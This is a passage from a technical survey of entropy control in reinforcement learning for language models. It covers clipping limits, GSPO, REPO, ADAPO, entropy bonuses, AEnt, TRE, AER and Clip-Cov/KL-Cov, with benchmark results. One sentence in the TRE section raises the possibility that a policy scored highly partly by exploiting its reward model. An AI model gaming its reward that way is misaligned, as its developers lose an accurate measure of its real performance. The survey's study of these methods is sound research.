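Clip-Higher kept entropy higher, but its measured effect on accuracy was small. The team trained Qwen2.5-32B with 16 gradient steps per batch and tested it on AIME 2024, averaging accuracy over 32 attempts per problem. Plain GRPO scored 30%. Ignoring responses cut off at the length limit raised this to 36%, and adding Clip-Higher raised it to 38%. Changing the length penalty and how the loss was averaged raised it to 42%. Finally, the team drew extra prompts until every group in the batch contained both right and wrong responses, which raised accuracy to 50%. Clip-Higher accounts for 2 of the 20 points gained, but the team added the changes in only one order, and a different order might have divided the gain differently.

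*Rethinking Entropy Interventions in RLVR* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found a similarly modest effect on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Raising the upper limit to 0.28 increased GRPO's average score over six mathematics benchmarks from 44.2% to 44.7%. Scores rose on AIME 2024 and fell on AIME 2025.

### The separate effects of the two limits

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning*, split the entropy change into three parts. Let S = −log π(a | s) − H, which is positive for tokens that are rarer than average in their context. For a tabular policy trained with the natural policy gradient, one step changes entropy by approximately

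ΔH ≈ η d ( E[A S] + p E[max(−A, 0) S | ρ < 1 − ε_low] − q E[max(A, 0) S | ρ > 1 + ε_high] )

Here d is how often the sampling policy visits the context, p is the probability of drawing a token below the lower limit, and q is the probability of drawing one above the upper limit. The first term is the covariance effect from the previous section. The second term raises entropy if the penalised tokens below the lower limit are rare, because clipping cancels their penalties. The third lowers entropy if the rewarded tokens above the upper limit are rare, because clipping cancels their gains.

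These signs depend on the shape of the distribution. Park and colleagues prove them for a single sampled update when one token has nearly all the probability and the policy samples it. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and ε = 0.2, their condition requires the top token to have a probability of about 98.7%. In a Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct run, the top token's probability was at least 99% at 63% of positions at the start and at 86% of positions after 360 steps. The theorem therefore covers most positions, but not the uncertain ones where the model chooses between approaches.

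To isolate the effect of clipping, Park and colleagues trained models with random rewards, which carry no information and so make the first term zero on average. Tightening the lower limit raised entropy, and tightening the upper limit reduced it. With both limits at 0.2, the upper limit had the stronger effect, and entropy fell in Qwen, Llama and Olmo models. This may be partly because the range is not symmetric in log-probability. A token's log-probability has to rise by only 0.18 nats to reach a ratio of 1.2, but must fall by 0.22 nats to reach 0.8. Entropy stayed roughly constant in a model with untrained weights, whose next-token distribution is almost uniform.

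They also tested the effect with AdamW, the optimiser that may explain why the covariance formula predicts individual steps poorly. After one ordinary update of Qwen2.5-3B, they made four copies of the model and the optimiser's state. They gave each copy the same second update with a different clipping rule, then measured entropy on identical text. Compared with no clipping, the lower limit alone raised entropy by 0.0005 nats, the upper limit alone reduced it by 0.0016, and both together reduced it by 0.0009. This is good evidence that the direction of both effects carries over to real networks, although it covers only one update.

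Park and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with real rewards, removing the upper and lower limits one at a time, with three training runs per setting. Without the upper limit, pass@32 averaged 58.5% over four mathematics benchmarks, compared with 53.5% with both limits at 0.2. Average accuracy per attempt hardly changed, at 38.2% without the upper limit and 38.0% with both. Without the lower limit, pass@32 fell to 50.2% and accuracy per attempt to 35.6%. Across a grid of 15 settings on a smaller model, entropy was also strongly related to pass@32 but not clearly related to accuracy per attempt. Loosening the upper limit thus seems to improve the model's chance of solving a problem in many attempts more than its accuracy on a single attempt.

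Researchers disagree about how the loss of entropy affects accuracy. Park and colleagues suggest that lower entropy may explain why random rewards sometimes improve benchmark scores. Chen and colleagues also find that clipping lowers entropy under random rewards, but conclude that neither clipping nor lower entropy causes the improvement.

### When entropy collapses or explodes

Hao and colleagues varied each limit over a wider range and measured average accuracy on the six mathematics benchmarks.

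| Limit changed | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper (ε_high) | 44.0% | 44.2% | 43.7% | 42.3% |
| Lower (ε_low) | 43.7% | 44.2% | 42.5% | 42.0% |

A large ε_high made entropy fall at first and then grow for the rest of training, while a large ε_low quickly drove it towards zero. Both hurt accuracy. Hao and colleagues explain that very high entropy is harmful because an overly random policy seldom produces a sound chain of reasoning, so many groups contain no success to learn from.

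They conclude that a stable, intermediate entropy is best, but these results only weakly support that. The standard setting of 0.2 for both limits had the best score in the table, even though entropy fell close to zero there too. In another experiment, they almost removed clipping by setting ε_high = 5 and ε_low = 0.99. GRPO's entropy again tended to collapse, yet its average score was 44.9%. Extreme values of one limit can clearly do harm, but entropy alone does not predict the score.

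### GSPO and the ratio for a whole response

Group Sequence Policy Optimization (GSPO) applies clipping to whole responses. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, developed it at Alibaba for the Qwen3 models. They argue that because the reward judges the whole response, the correction for old samples should do so too. A token's own ratio rests on a single draw from the next-token distribution, so it adds noise that builds up over long responses. GSPO replaces it with

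s_i = ( π_θ(y_i | x) / π_old(y_i | x) )^(1/|y_i|) = exp( (1/|y_i|) Σ_t log ρ_(i,t) )

This is the geometric mean of the token ratios. Without the exponent 1/|y_i|, a few tokens could change the ratio a lot, and responses of different lengths would need different clipping limits. GSPO clips s_i the way GRPO clips ρ. GSPO's gradient weights all tokens in a response by s_i, whereas GRPO's weights each token by its own ratio.

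Because s_i is an average over many tokens, most of which barely change, its clipping limits are much closer to 1. Zheng and colleagues set them 0.0003 below 1 and 0.0004 above, compared with 0.2 and 0.27 in the GRPO runs they compared against. For a 1,000-token response, the upper limit lets the probability of the whole response rise by a factor of 1.0004^1000, or about 1.49. If only one token changed, its probability could rise by 49%, more than the 27% allowed in the GRPO runs. But the limit applies to the combined change across all tokens, and once that change exceeds it, every token in the response loses its gradient.

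Petrenko and colleagues calculate that GSPO's upper limit is tighter than DAPO's for responses shorter than 617 tokens, and its lower limit is tighter for responses shorter than 744 tokens. The calculation compares GSPO's limits for a whole response with DAPO's limits for one token, so it is only a rough guide to which method restricts exploration more.

When training Qwen3-30B-A3B, GSPO clipped about 100 times the share of tokens that GRPO did, yet learned faster with the same amount of computing. Qwen3-30B-A3B is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. After each update, about 10% of the subnetworks used for the same response changed, which made individual token ratios jump. Unlike GSPO, GRPO needed a procedure that reused the old choice of subnetworks.

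An experiment in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) suggests that the benefit comes from clipping whole responses. Removing the weight s_i from GSPO while keeping its clipping rule gave almost the same learning curves on the same model. This is unsurprising, since a response within the limits has a weight between 0.9997 and 1.0004.

The shared limit can hinder exploration because GSPO keeps or drops all the steps in a response together, even when one rare and useful step appears among hundreds of routine ones. *HISPO* (2026) criticises GSPO for not distinguishing between segments of the reasoning, and *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) says that such cautious limits may slow learning.

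### A bound on the entropy change and its gap

Petrenko and colleagues state that PPO's clipping keeps the new entropy in each context within a fixed proportion of the old:

(1 − ε_low) H(π_old) ≤ H(π_new) ≤ (1 + ε_high) H(π_old)

The proof assumes that the ratio of every token in the vocabulary is between 1 − ε_low and 1 + ε_high. Gibbs' inequality says that for any two distributions, −Σ π_new log π_new ≤ −Σ π_new log π_old. Therefore

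H(π_new) ≤ Σ_v π_new(v) (−log π_old(v)) ≤ (1 + ε_high) Σ_v π_old(v) (−log π_old(v)) = (1 + ε_high) H(π_old)

The second step is valid because −log π_old(v) is never negative. For the lower bound, the assumption also gives π_old(v) ≤ π_new(v) / (1 − ε_low). Repeating the argument with the two policies swapped gives H(π_old) ≤ H(π_new) / (1 − ε_low).

The proof is correct, but PPO does not guarantee its assumption. Clipping removes the gradient of a sampled token whose ratio is already outside the range. It doesn't stop a single large step from overshooting, and it doesn't limit changes to tokens that the policy did not sample. Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, and an update rewards the first until the probabilities are 0.999 and 0.001. The sampled token's ratio is 1.009, so clipping never applies to it. The other token's ratio is 0.1. Entropy falls from 0.056 to 0.008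 nats, which is a loss of 86%, while the bound allows 20%.

Even when the bound holds, entropy can collapse quickly. A 20% loss in each of ten successive batches would leave only 11% of the original entropy.

### How rounding changes the clipping range

Numerical precision can change how clipping behaves. Common training software rounds the model's outputs to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two to three significant digits, before computing the ratio from log-probabilities. Petrenko and colleagues prove that this makes the ratio too high on average:

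E[ρ_observed | ρ] ≈ ρ ( 1 + (u_new² + u_old²) / 24 )

where u_new and u_old are the gaps between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers near the two log-probabilities. The rounding errors are equally likely to be positive or negative, but the exponential function curves upwards, so an error of +0.01 raises the ratio slightly more than an error of −0.01 lowers it. Rewarded tokens then reach the upper limit too early and penalised tokens reach the lower limit too late. Both effects reduce entropy, and measurements from a DAPO run showed both.

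However, the average bias is tiny. For a token with probability 0.01, neighbouring values are 1/32 apart, so the formula gives a bias of about 0.008%, compared with a typical random error in the ratio of about 1.3%. The theorem correctly predicts the direction of the effect, but such a small bias probably doesn't explain its size.

Rounding changed the clipping outcome for fewer than 0.1% of tokens. Yet when the rounding was corrected and training used float16, which has three more bits of precision than bfloat16, DAPO's entropy on Qwen3-8B rose rapidly instead of collapsing. Float16 also reduced the mismatch between the software that generates responses and the software that trains on them, so the reversal isn't due to clipping alone. Some reported cases of entropy collapse may therefore be partly numerical artefacts. The rounding made no measurable difference to methods that take one step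 per batch, since they don't depend on clipping.

### REPO and ADAPO

Petrenko and colleagues propose two ways to control entropy directly. Regulated Entropy Policy Optimization (REPO) changes the advantage of each token to

A_REPO(s, a) = A(s, a) − β L(s, a)

where L is again the token's log-probability minus its average. For positive β, rare tokens get a higher advantage and common ones a lower one. If β is the same for all tokens in a context, the first-order effect on entropy can't be negative.

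One version, REPO-D, sets β according to the predicted loss of entropy. The version in the main experiments, REPO-R, sets β to ζ|A| and uses the plain log-probability in place of L. It therefore multiplies positive advantages by 1 − ζ log π and negative ones by 1 + ζ log π. With ζ at its maximum of 0.05, a successful token at probability 0.01 gets 1.23 times its usual advantage and a failed one gets 0.77 times. At probability 0.9, the factors are 1.005 and 0.995. Because β now varies between tokens, the guarantee about entropy no longer strictly applies. After each batch, a controller doubles ζ if entropy is below its initial level and halves it if entropy is above. If necessary, ζ becomes negative, which pushes entropy down.

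Adaptive DAPO (ADAPO) adjusts the upper clipping limit, ε_high, based on entropy. It keeps ε_low at 0.2 and starts ε_high at 0.28. When entropy is below its initial level, ADAPO raises ε_high by 5%, to at most 0.32. When entropy is above that level, it lowers ε_high by 5%, to no less than 0.2.

### Results on AppWorld and AIME

Petrenko and colleagues ran their main tests on AppWorld, a benchmark in which a model writes code to complete tasks in simulated apps. They trained on 90 tasks and tested on 168 normal and 417 harder ones. The table shows averages over three Qwen3-32B runs and the change in entropy from the start of training to the chosen checkpoint.

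| Method | Normal tasks | Harder tasks | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | 77% | 61% | −36% |
| GRPO | 67% | 46% | −57% |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 71% | 49% | +27% |
| REPO-R (on GRPO) | 73% | 54% | +7% |
| DAPO | 73% | 52% | +298% |
| ADAPO | 78% | 58% | +102% |
| GSPO | 69% | 51% | −14% |

The headline scores of 79% on normal tasks and 71% on harder ones, records at the time, were the best results of RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), not of REPO or ADAPO. RLOO compares each response with the average of the others in its group and takes one step per batch. It has no clipping or entropy control, and the model it trained lost over a third of its entropy. The scores are therefore stronger evidence for using fresh samples and careful arithmetic than for preserving entropy.

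REPO-R improved on GRPO, and ADAPO improved on DAPO, including with the smaller Qwen3-8B. On that model, however, GSPO scored 56% and 32%, ahead of ADAPO (53% and 30%) and REPO-R (49% and 25%).

Higher entropy did not help on AIME, where Petrenko and colleagues limited responses to 4,096 tokens. With Qwen3-32B, GRPO solved 51% of the 2024 problems, REPO-R 49%, ADAPO 46% and DAPO 43%. DAPO's entropy had risen to about six times its initial level.

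Preserving entropy was more useful when training continued on a new task. Qwen3-8B models trained with GRPO on AIME and then on AppWorld, or in the opposite order, learned poorly in the second stage. Models trained with DAPO or REPO-R started the second stage with more entropy and did better. An algorithm's effect on entropy also depends on the starting model. With Qwen2.5-32B, RLOO lost entropy rapidly, while LOOP, a close relative of GRPO, did not. The pattern was the reverse with Qwen3.

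## Entropy regularisation

Clipping changes policy entropy as a side effect of limiting each update. An entropy bonus targets it directly, by adding the average entropy of the next-token distribution to the objective:

J_total(θ) = J(θ) + α E_t[ H(π_θ(· | s_t)) ]

Here J is the PPO or GRPO objective and α is the entropy coefficient. With a larger α, an extra nat of entropy can offset a larger loss of reward. HAEPO, a later method, applies an entropy term to the weights of whole responses instead.

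### The gradient and the coefficient

Raising the logit of token a changes entropy at the rate −π_a (log π_a + H), so the bonus pushes each logit by α times that rate. In the earlier example with token probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the rates are −0.31, +0.16 and +0.15, while a reward for the most likely token pushes the logits by +0.21, −0.14 and −0.07. α would have to be about 0.67 to cancel the reward's push on that token.

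Coefficients for language models are usually closer to 0.001, but even a bonus this small can still matter because most tokens in a long response hardly affect whether the answer is right. At those positions, the reward gradients roughly cancel over many samples, while the bonus keeps pushing the policy towards higher entropy.

For a single choice with expected rewards r_a, the policy that maximises reward plus α times entropy is

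π_a ∝ exp(r_a / α)

For two tokens with values 1 and 0, an entropy coefficient α of 0.5 gives the better token a probability of 0.88, and an α of 0.1 gives it 0.99995. Tokens of equal value end up equally likely at any positive α.

These formulas treat the text before each token as fixed. If the bonus is the total entropy of the response, a token also affects the entropy of everything after it. Shen (2025), in *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms*, derives the gradient for that case:

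∇H_total = −E[ Σ_t ∇ log π_θ(a_t | s_t) Σ_(k≥t) log π_θ(a_k | s_k) ]

Differentiating −E[Σ log π] gives two terms. The first comes from the change in the log-probabilities themselves and averages to zero because probabilities always sum to 1. The second comes from the change in which responses the policy samples. Since the choice at position t can't alter earlier tokens, each token gets credit only for its own improbability and that of all later tokens. This directly favours long responses. At 0.3 nats per token, going from 1,000 to 2,000 tokens adds 300 nats, which adds 0.3 to the reward at α = 0.001. The averaged bonus doesn't directly favour length.

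Shen traces entropy regularisation to a 1991 paper by Ronald Williams and Jing Peng. It later became common in reinforcement learning for games and robotics, including in A3C (2016), PPO (2017) and Soft Actor-Critic (2018). There, the entropy bonus stops the policy from settling on a moderately good action before it has tried better ones. GRPO and DAPO do not use the bonus.

### Why a uniform bonus is fragile for language models

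An entropy bonus doesn't distinguish between plausible and nonsensical alternatives. This is a bigger problem for language models than for agents playing Atari games, which offer around ten actions and where a poor one is often recoverable. A language model chooses among about 150,000 tokens, of which only a few continue the text sensibly. If a policy is certain of one token, moving 1% of the probability to a single plausible alternative raises entropy to 0.056 nats. Spreading that 1% over the whole vocabulary raises it to 0.175 nats, so the bonus is about three times as large for noise as for a plausible alternative.

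The reward has to keep the probability of this tail of bad tokens low. In the one-choice formula, if every bad token lowers expected reward by Δ, keeping their combined probability at 0.001 requires Δ to be about 18.8 times the coefficient α. The required Δ is 0.019 when α is 0.001, 0.19 when α is 0.01, and 1.9 when α is 0.1, which is more than the entire reward for a correct answer. A model that solves only 2.5% of its problems has an average reward of 0.025, so early in training a token that ruins the answer lowers expected reward very little. Implementations often rescale advantages, which changes these thresholds, but a coefficient that is safe for a strong model may be far too high for a weak one.

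Even a small chance of sampling a bad token at each step also compounds over a response. If each step puts a probability of δ on tokens that ruin the answer, a response of T tokens avoids them all with probability (1 − δ)^T. At δ = 0.001, this is 97% for 32 tokens, 60% for 512 and 2% for 4,000.

In *TRE*, Huang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of response length by training Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with PPO under different token limits. They used MATH, a set of competition problems, and Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. At the shortest limits, 512 tokens for MATH and 32 for Countdown, entropy bonus coefficients of 0.001 and 0.0001 improved accuracy. On MATH, every coefficient they tried reduced accuracy once the limit reached 4,096 tokens. On Countdown, a coefficient of 0.01 reduced accuracy by 30.0 percentage points at 32 tokens. At 512 tokens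 it reduced accuracy by 64.1 points from plain PPO's 64.1%, so the model solved almost no problems.

A small entropy bonus did little harm even at full length. With a coefficient of 0.001, the 1.5B model lost 0.4 points on MATH and 0.9 on Countdown, while the 7B model gained 0.1 and 0.2. The experiments did not measure how much probability shifted to invalid tokens. The formula also assumes that the model never recovers from an invalid token, although reasoning models often correct themselves. The results fit the explanation well but don't rule out others.

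### What the theory says about the bias

Shen first shows why a policy without a bonus stops learning. The size of the reward gradient is at most twice the total entropy of a response, so updates approach zero as entropy does. A small gradient does not guarantee a good policy. Shen's bound on the gap to the best policy is loose when the current policy gives every optimal response a low probability, which is again the coverage problem.

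With the bonus, if the gradient of the combined objective has size at most g, the gap to the best achievable reward is at most

g² / (2αC) + α ( T log |V| − log M )

Here |V| is the vocabulary size, M is the number of optimal responses, and C depends on the policy. As the gradient becomes small, the first term shrinks faster than it would without the bonus. The second term is a bias that arises because the objective now includes entropy as well as reward. It grows with response length and vocabulary size, and is smaller when many responses are optimal.

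The formula supports the direction of the argument, but neither term gives a usable estimate of the effect's size in a real model. With T = 1,000, |V| = 150,000, α = 0.001 and one optimal response, the bias term is 11.9, although the reward for a correct answer is only 1. C includes the square of the smallest token probability, and with that vocabulary the square can't exceed about 4 × 10⁻¹¹.

Shen's simulation has a single choice among 100,000 actions, of which a few earn a reward of 1 and 500 earn 0.2. The entropy bonus helped when 10 or 15 actions were optimal but not when 5 or 1 were, even with a tuned coefficient. Because the task has only one step, this result shows that a large action space alone can cancel the benefit.

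### Runs that collapsed or exploded

In *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about training on one or a few GPUs, Verma (2026) documents the training of a search agent with 4 billion parameters. The first version had no entropy bonus, and its entropy fell from 0.188 to 0.070 nats over 250 steps. Responses to the same question and their rewards became similar, and learning stalled without any visible error.

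The second and third versions added an entropy bonus. Entropy still collapsed when the coefficient was low, and when it was high, entropy exploded and the agent produced incoherent text. Verma argues that the bonus exerts a constant force while the pressure towards collapse varies, so a coefficient that balances the two at step 50 may be too weak at step 200 or too strong at step 400.

GRPO may make an entropy explosion harder to stop. When every response in a group fails, the reward contributes no gradient, but the entropy bonus still does. Such groups become more common as responses grow more random.

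A few runs of one agent are not enough to establish Verma's conclusion that a global bonus has no stable setting, but other experiments show similar instability. In one of Shen's GRPO runs with a constant coefficient, entropy was steady for about 200 steps and then fluctuated sharply. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning with Exploration*, saw a sudden spike after step 1,500.

The right coefficient also depends on the training problems. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Entropy Regularization*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base separately on easy school problems and hard competition problems, with coefficients from 0.0001 to 0.1. A stronger bonus improved accuracy on the hard set and reduced it on the easy one, but at 0.1 accuracy dropped abruptly on both and responses became much longer. A constant bonus can still work if it is tuned. A tuned fixed coefficient raised the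 average score of the larger Qwen3-8B-Base over four benchmarks from 46.0% to 48.8%.

### Entropy over a reduced token set

Shen's method, AEnt, removes the least likely tokens before measuring entropy. Let K(s) be the set of tokens that remain in context s. AEnt rescales their probabilities to sum to 1 and computes

H_K(s) = −Σ_(v∈K(s)) q(v | s) log q(v | s), with q(v | s) = π_θ(v | s) / Σ_(u∈K(s)) π_θ(u | s)

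The method also adjusts the coefficient α. If the entropy H_K falls below a lower limit, α rises in proportion to the shortfall, and if H_K exceeds an upper limit, α falls in proportion to the excess. In one setup, the limits were 0.15 and 0.24 nats, and α changed by 0.002 times the shortfall or excess at each step. An entropy of 0.05 nats would then raise α from 0.0020 to 0.0022 in one step. Fixed bounds kept α between 0.0006 and 0.009.

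Shen compared AEnt with plain GRPO and with GRPO plus an ordinary bonus. The table gives simple averages over six mathematics benchmarks, with four attempts per problem.

| Model and training data | GRPO | Ordinary bonus | AEnt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, MATH | 45.0% | 45.2% | 46.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, OpenR1-Math | 61.6% | 62.5% | 64.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, DeepMath | 51.4% | 51.5% | 54.2% |

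AEnt also reached GRPO's best score sooner on the two smaller models, taking 35 GPU-hours instead of 57 on one and 186 instead of 237 on the other. But for these two models Shen reported scores from the checkpoint with the highest average test score, which makes every method's scores higher than they would be on new problems.

The theory doesn't explain the improvement. AEnt removed only 25% to 33% of the vocabulary in these runs, leaving at least 100,000 tokens. The bias depends on the logarithm of the vocabulary size, and removing a third of the tokens lowers that logarithm by only about 3%. The adaptive coefficient doesn't clearly explain the improvement either. In a direct comparison, a constant coefficient gave a similar score, although entropy and response length then grew out of control.

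### Entropy within a trust region

Trust Region Entropy (TRE), proposed by Huang, Lu and colleagues, removes far more of the vocabulary. One version, TRE-K, keeps only the K most likely tokens, with K = 2 in the main experiments. The other, TRE-P, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability reaches 0.99. If a single token reaches 0.99, that position gets no bonus, so TRE-P acts only where the model is uncertain.

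As in AEnt, the entropy comes from the rescaled probabilities of the remaining tokens. TRE then multiplies it by log |V| / log |K(s)|, so that the largest possible bonus is the same as for the full vocabulary:

J_total = J + α E_t[ ( log |V| / log |K(s_t)| ) H_K(s_t) ]

The paper's pseudocode omits a minus sign and, as written, would reward certainty, but the measured confidence of the trained models is consistent with the formula above.

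The table compares the methods after PPO training, with eight samples for each of 5,000 test problems. All entropy bonuses use α = 0.001. KL-Cov, described below, restrains selected tokens.

| Method | MATH, 1.5B | Countdown, 1.5B | MATH, 7B | Countdown, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 57.0% | 64.1% | 73.5% | 72.4% |
| Ordinary bonus | 56.6% | 63.2% | 73.7% | 72.6% |
| KL-Cov | 58.2% | 66.5% | 73.8% | 73.4% |
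| TRE-K | 58.3% | 66.3% | 74.3% | 74.8% |
| TRE-P | 58.3% | 67.0% | 74.3% | 75.3% |

The gains are consistent but small, and they are hard to attribute to the choice of tokens because the scaling factor also makes the bonus much stronger. With two tokens the factor is about 17, so TRE-K at α = 0.001 has an effective α of 0.017 on those tokens. Larger sets did worse, with TRE-K falling to 65.0% on Countdown at K = 10, but the factor there is only about 5, so the bonus was also weaker. A comparison at equal bonus strength would separate the effect of token choice from the effect of strength.

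TRE doesn't fully prevent the tail from gaining probability either. Suppose the top two tokens have probabilities of 0.90 and 0.09, and the rest share 0.01. Lowering the first logit by 0.1 and raising the second by 0.1 increases the entropy of the pair, but it also raises the tail's share from 1% to 1.08%, because the top token loses more probability than the second gains. In TRE-K's Countdown run, the average probability of the top token dropped to about 0.67 in the middle of training. With TRE-P, it was more stable and settled at about 0.9, compared with 0.99 for plain PPO.

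The largest improvement was on general instructions, where a reward model graded the responses. TRE-P raised the 1.5B model's average score from 3.24 to 3.88. The reward model's scores ranged from −3.5 to 4.0 on its training data, so the policy may have reached 3.88 partly by learning to exploit the reward model. Huang, Lu and colleagues did not examine this possibility.

### An adaptive coefficient

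Adaptive Entropy Regularization (AER), from Zhang and colleagues, keeps the full vocabulary but varies the coefficient by prompt and over time. For a prompt q on which a fraction g(q) of the sampled responses are correct, the coefficient is

α_t(q) = α_t · max(0, g₀ − g(q)) / g₀

with g₀ = 0.2 by default. A prompt with no correct response gets the full α_t, one with a single success in 16 gets 69% of it, and any prompt that the model solves at least 20% of the time gets none. This puts the bonus where GRPO's own signal is weakest.

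The second part sets a target entropy, H* = 0.4 H₀, where H₀ is the entropy at the first training step. A fixed target would suit some runs and not others, since Zhang and colleagues measured starting values from about 0.07 to 1.44 nats depending on the model, data and sampling temperature. The third part moves the global coefficient towards the target after each step:

α_(t+1) = max( 0, α_t + 0.005 · sign(H* − H_t) )

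Because 0.005 is already larger than many fixed coefficients, this rule can act almost like a switch, turning the bonus on when entropy is below the target and off when it is above.

Zhang and colleagues trained two models on mathematics problems and averaged the results over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH-500. Clip-Higher is DAPO's raised clipping limit. The last two competing methods in the table are discussed below.

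| Method | Pass@1, 4B | Pass@32, 4B | Pass@1, 8B | Pass@32, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 43.9% | 64.0% | 46.0% | 66.0% |
| Clip-Higher | 45.3% | 63.9% | 51.3% | 74.5% |
| Entropy in the advantage | 40.7% | 62.6% | 46.3% | 63.6% |
| KL-Cov | 45.6% | 68.6% | 48.4% | 72.5% |
| Clip-Cov | 50.1% | 70.6% | 55.0% | 75.2% |
| AER | 51.1% | 72.5% | 55.4% | 76.0% |

AER is well ahead of GRPO but only 0.4 to 1.0 points ahead of Clip-Cov at pass@1, which is too small a lead to show which of the two is better. Zhang and colleagues also chose each method's checkpoint by its score on AIME 2025, one of the four test sets.

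Their ablations on the 8B model are more useful. A fixed coefficient gave an average of 48.8%. Varying the coefficient by prompt raised this to 53.7%, controlling entropy over time raised it to 53.5%, and doing both raised it to 55.4%. The best average in the ablations, 55.8%, came from setting g₀ = 0, which restricts the bonus to prompts with no correct response. The exact entropy target mattered less, with averages between 54.1% and 55.4% for targets from 20% to 100% of the starting entropy. These results favour directing the bonus to hard prompts over searching for one ideal level of entropy.

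AER also helped outside the main setup, in runs of fewer than 500 steps. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-30B-A3B reached 33.0% with AER, 30.3% with Clip-Higher and 25.7% with GRPO. Llama-3.1-8B improved little with any of the methods, scoring 16.1% on MATH-500 with AER and 15.9% with Clip-Higher.

### An entropy term in the advantage

Cheng and colleagues use entropy to decide which tokens to reinforce more strongly. They found that words that direct an argument, such as "because" and "however", tend to appear where the model is uncertain, as do sentences in which it checks its work. Their method adds a term to each token's advantage:

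A′_t = A_t + min( c H_t , |A_t| / κ )

For GRPO, c = 0.4 and κ = 2. At a position with 1 nat of entropy, an advantage of 1 becomes 1.4 and an advantage of −1 becomes −0.6. The second part of the minimum limits the change to half the advantage's magnitude, so a negative advantage never becomes positive. If the advantage is zero, the term is zero too, so a group with equal rewards still provides no learning signal.

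This method treats H_t as a constant during training, so unlike an entropy bonus, it has no gradient that would raise entropy. In a successful response, it further raises the probability of the sampled tokens where the model was uncertain, which makes the model more certain there next time. After 2,000 steps, entropy was 0.17 nats with the method and 0.34 without it. Both runs used a raised clipping limit, and entropy fell to 0.03 in a run without the raised limit. REPO, by contrast, changes advantages according to each token's probability to preserve entropy.

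When Cheng and colleagues added their method to GRPO training of Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy per attempt rose slightly, from 10.7% to 11.8% on AIME 2025 and from 55.3% to 58.5% on MATH-500. Pass@256 on AIME 2024 rose from 46.7% to 56.7%, or three more problems out of 30. The untrained model reached 66.7%, so the method reversed only half of the drop from GRPO training. With Qwen2.5-Math-7B, pass@256 rose from 57.4% to 63.6% on AIME 2025 but fell from 83.3% to 80.0% on AIME 2024.

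An ordinary entropy bonus did worse in most of the comparisons but had better accuracy per attempt on AIME 2024, at 16.0% compared with 12.6%. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, the advantage term scored 3.2 points below plain GRPO on the 4B model and 0.3 points above it on the 8B model. The benefit evidently depends on the model and training setup.

### Limits on high-covariance tokens

Clip-Cov and KL-Cov come from Cui and colleagues, who traced the fall in entropy to the covariance between log-probability and advantage. Both methods leave most updates alone and restrain the few tokens that contribute most to it. For token i in a batch, the contribution is

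c_i = ( log π_θ(a_i | s_i) − mean log-probability ) × ( A_i − mean advantage )

Clip-Cov randomly selects a small number of tokens whose c_i lies within a set range and removes their gradients. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) gives the original settings as a range of 1 to 5 and a fraction of 0.0002, or 200 tokens in a batch of a million. KL-Cov takes the tokens with the highest c_i and keeps their gradients, but subtracts a penalty from their objective:

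ρ_i A_i − β KL(π_old ‖ π_θ)

The penalty, usually with β = 1, keeps the policy close to the one that generated the batch. This differs from a KL penalty to a frozen reference model.

Clip-Cov should mostly cancel penalties on rare tokens, rather than updates to tokens on which the model has become overconfident. Suppose the average log-probability in the batch is −0.3 and the average advantage is zero. A nearly certain token in a successful response with an advantage of 1 has a c_i of only 0.3, while a token with probability 0.01 in a failed response with an advantage of −1 has a c_i of 4.3. Likely tokens reach Clip-Cov's lower limit of 1 only when their advantage exceeds about 3.3, which under GRPO means that fewer than one response in 12 succeeds. The lower clipping limit in PPO has much the same effect, and Park and colleagues found that this limit raises entropy.

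*Recipe* (2025), part of the documentation for the widely used training library verl, gives the developers' own results. The full table for Qwen2.5-32B follows, in per cent.

| Benchmark | GRPO | Clip-Higher | Clip-Cov | KL-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 21.8 | 35.6 | 32.3 | 36.8 |
| AIME25 | 16.2 | 22.3 | 22.7 | 30.8 |
| AMC | 69.7 | 69.5 | 67.2 | 74.5 |
| MATH-500 | 84.2 | 77.2 | 87.0 | 84.6 |
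| OMNI-MATH | 35.2 | 35.1 | 42.0 | 39.1 |
| OlympiadBench | 43.6 | 42.5 | 57.2 | 49.0 |
| Minerva | 45.5 | 43.0 | 46.0 | 46.3 |
| Reported average | 45.8 | 47.2 | 50.3 | 52.2 |

KL-Cov raises the AIME24 score from 21.8% to 36.8%, but raising the clipping limit alone reaches 35.6%. The evidence for choosing KL-Cov over this simpler change comes from the other benchmarks. KL-Cov leads the raised limit by 8.5 points on AIME25 and 7.4 on MATH-500, where the raised limit did worse than plain GRPO. The reported averages are not simple means of the benchmark scores, but simple means rank the methods in the same order.

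Clip-Cov scored below GRPO on AMC, although the page describes improvements on every benchmark. The differences were smaller on Qwen2.5-7B, where average accuracy was 38.6% for GRPO, 38.8% with the raised limit, 40.4% for Clip-Cov and 40.6% for KL-Cov. After GRPO's entropy levelled off, KL-Cov's was more than ten times as high, but its accuracy was only modestly higher.

Later comparisons of KL-Cov are hard to combine because researchers apply it to very different shares of the tokens. *HEALing Entropy Collapse* (2026) restrains the top 0.02%, Zhang and colleagues 0.2%, and Huang, Lu and colleagues 20%. At 20%, KL-Cov is closer to a general restraint on updates than to a correction for a few outliers.

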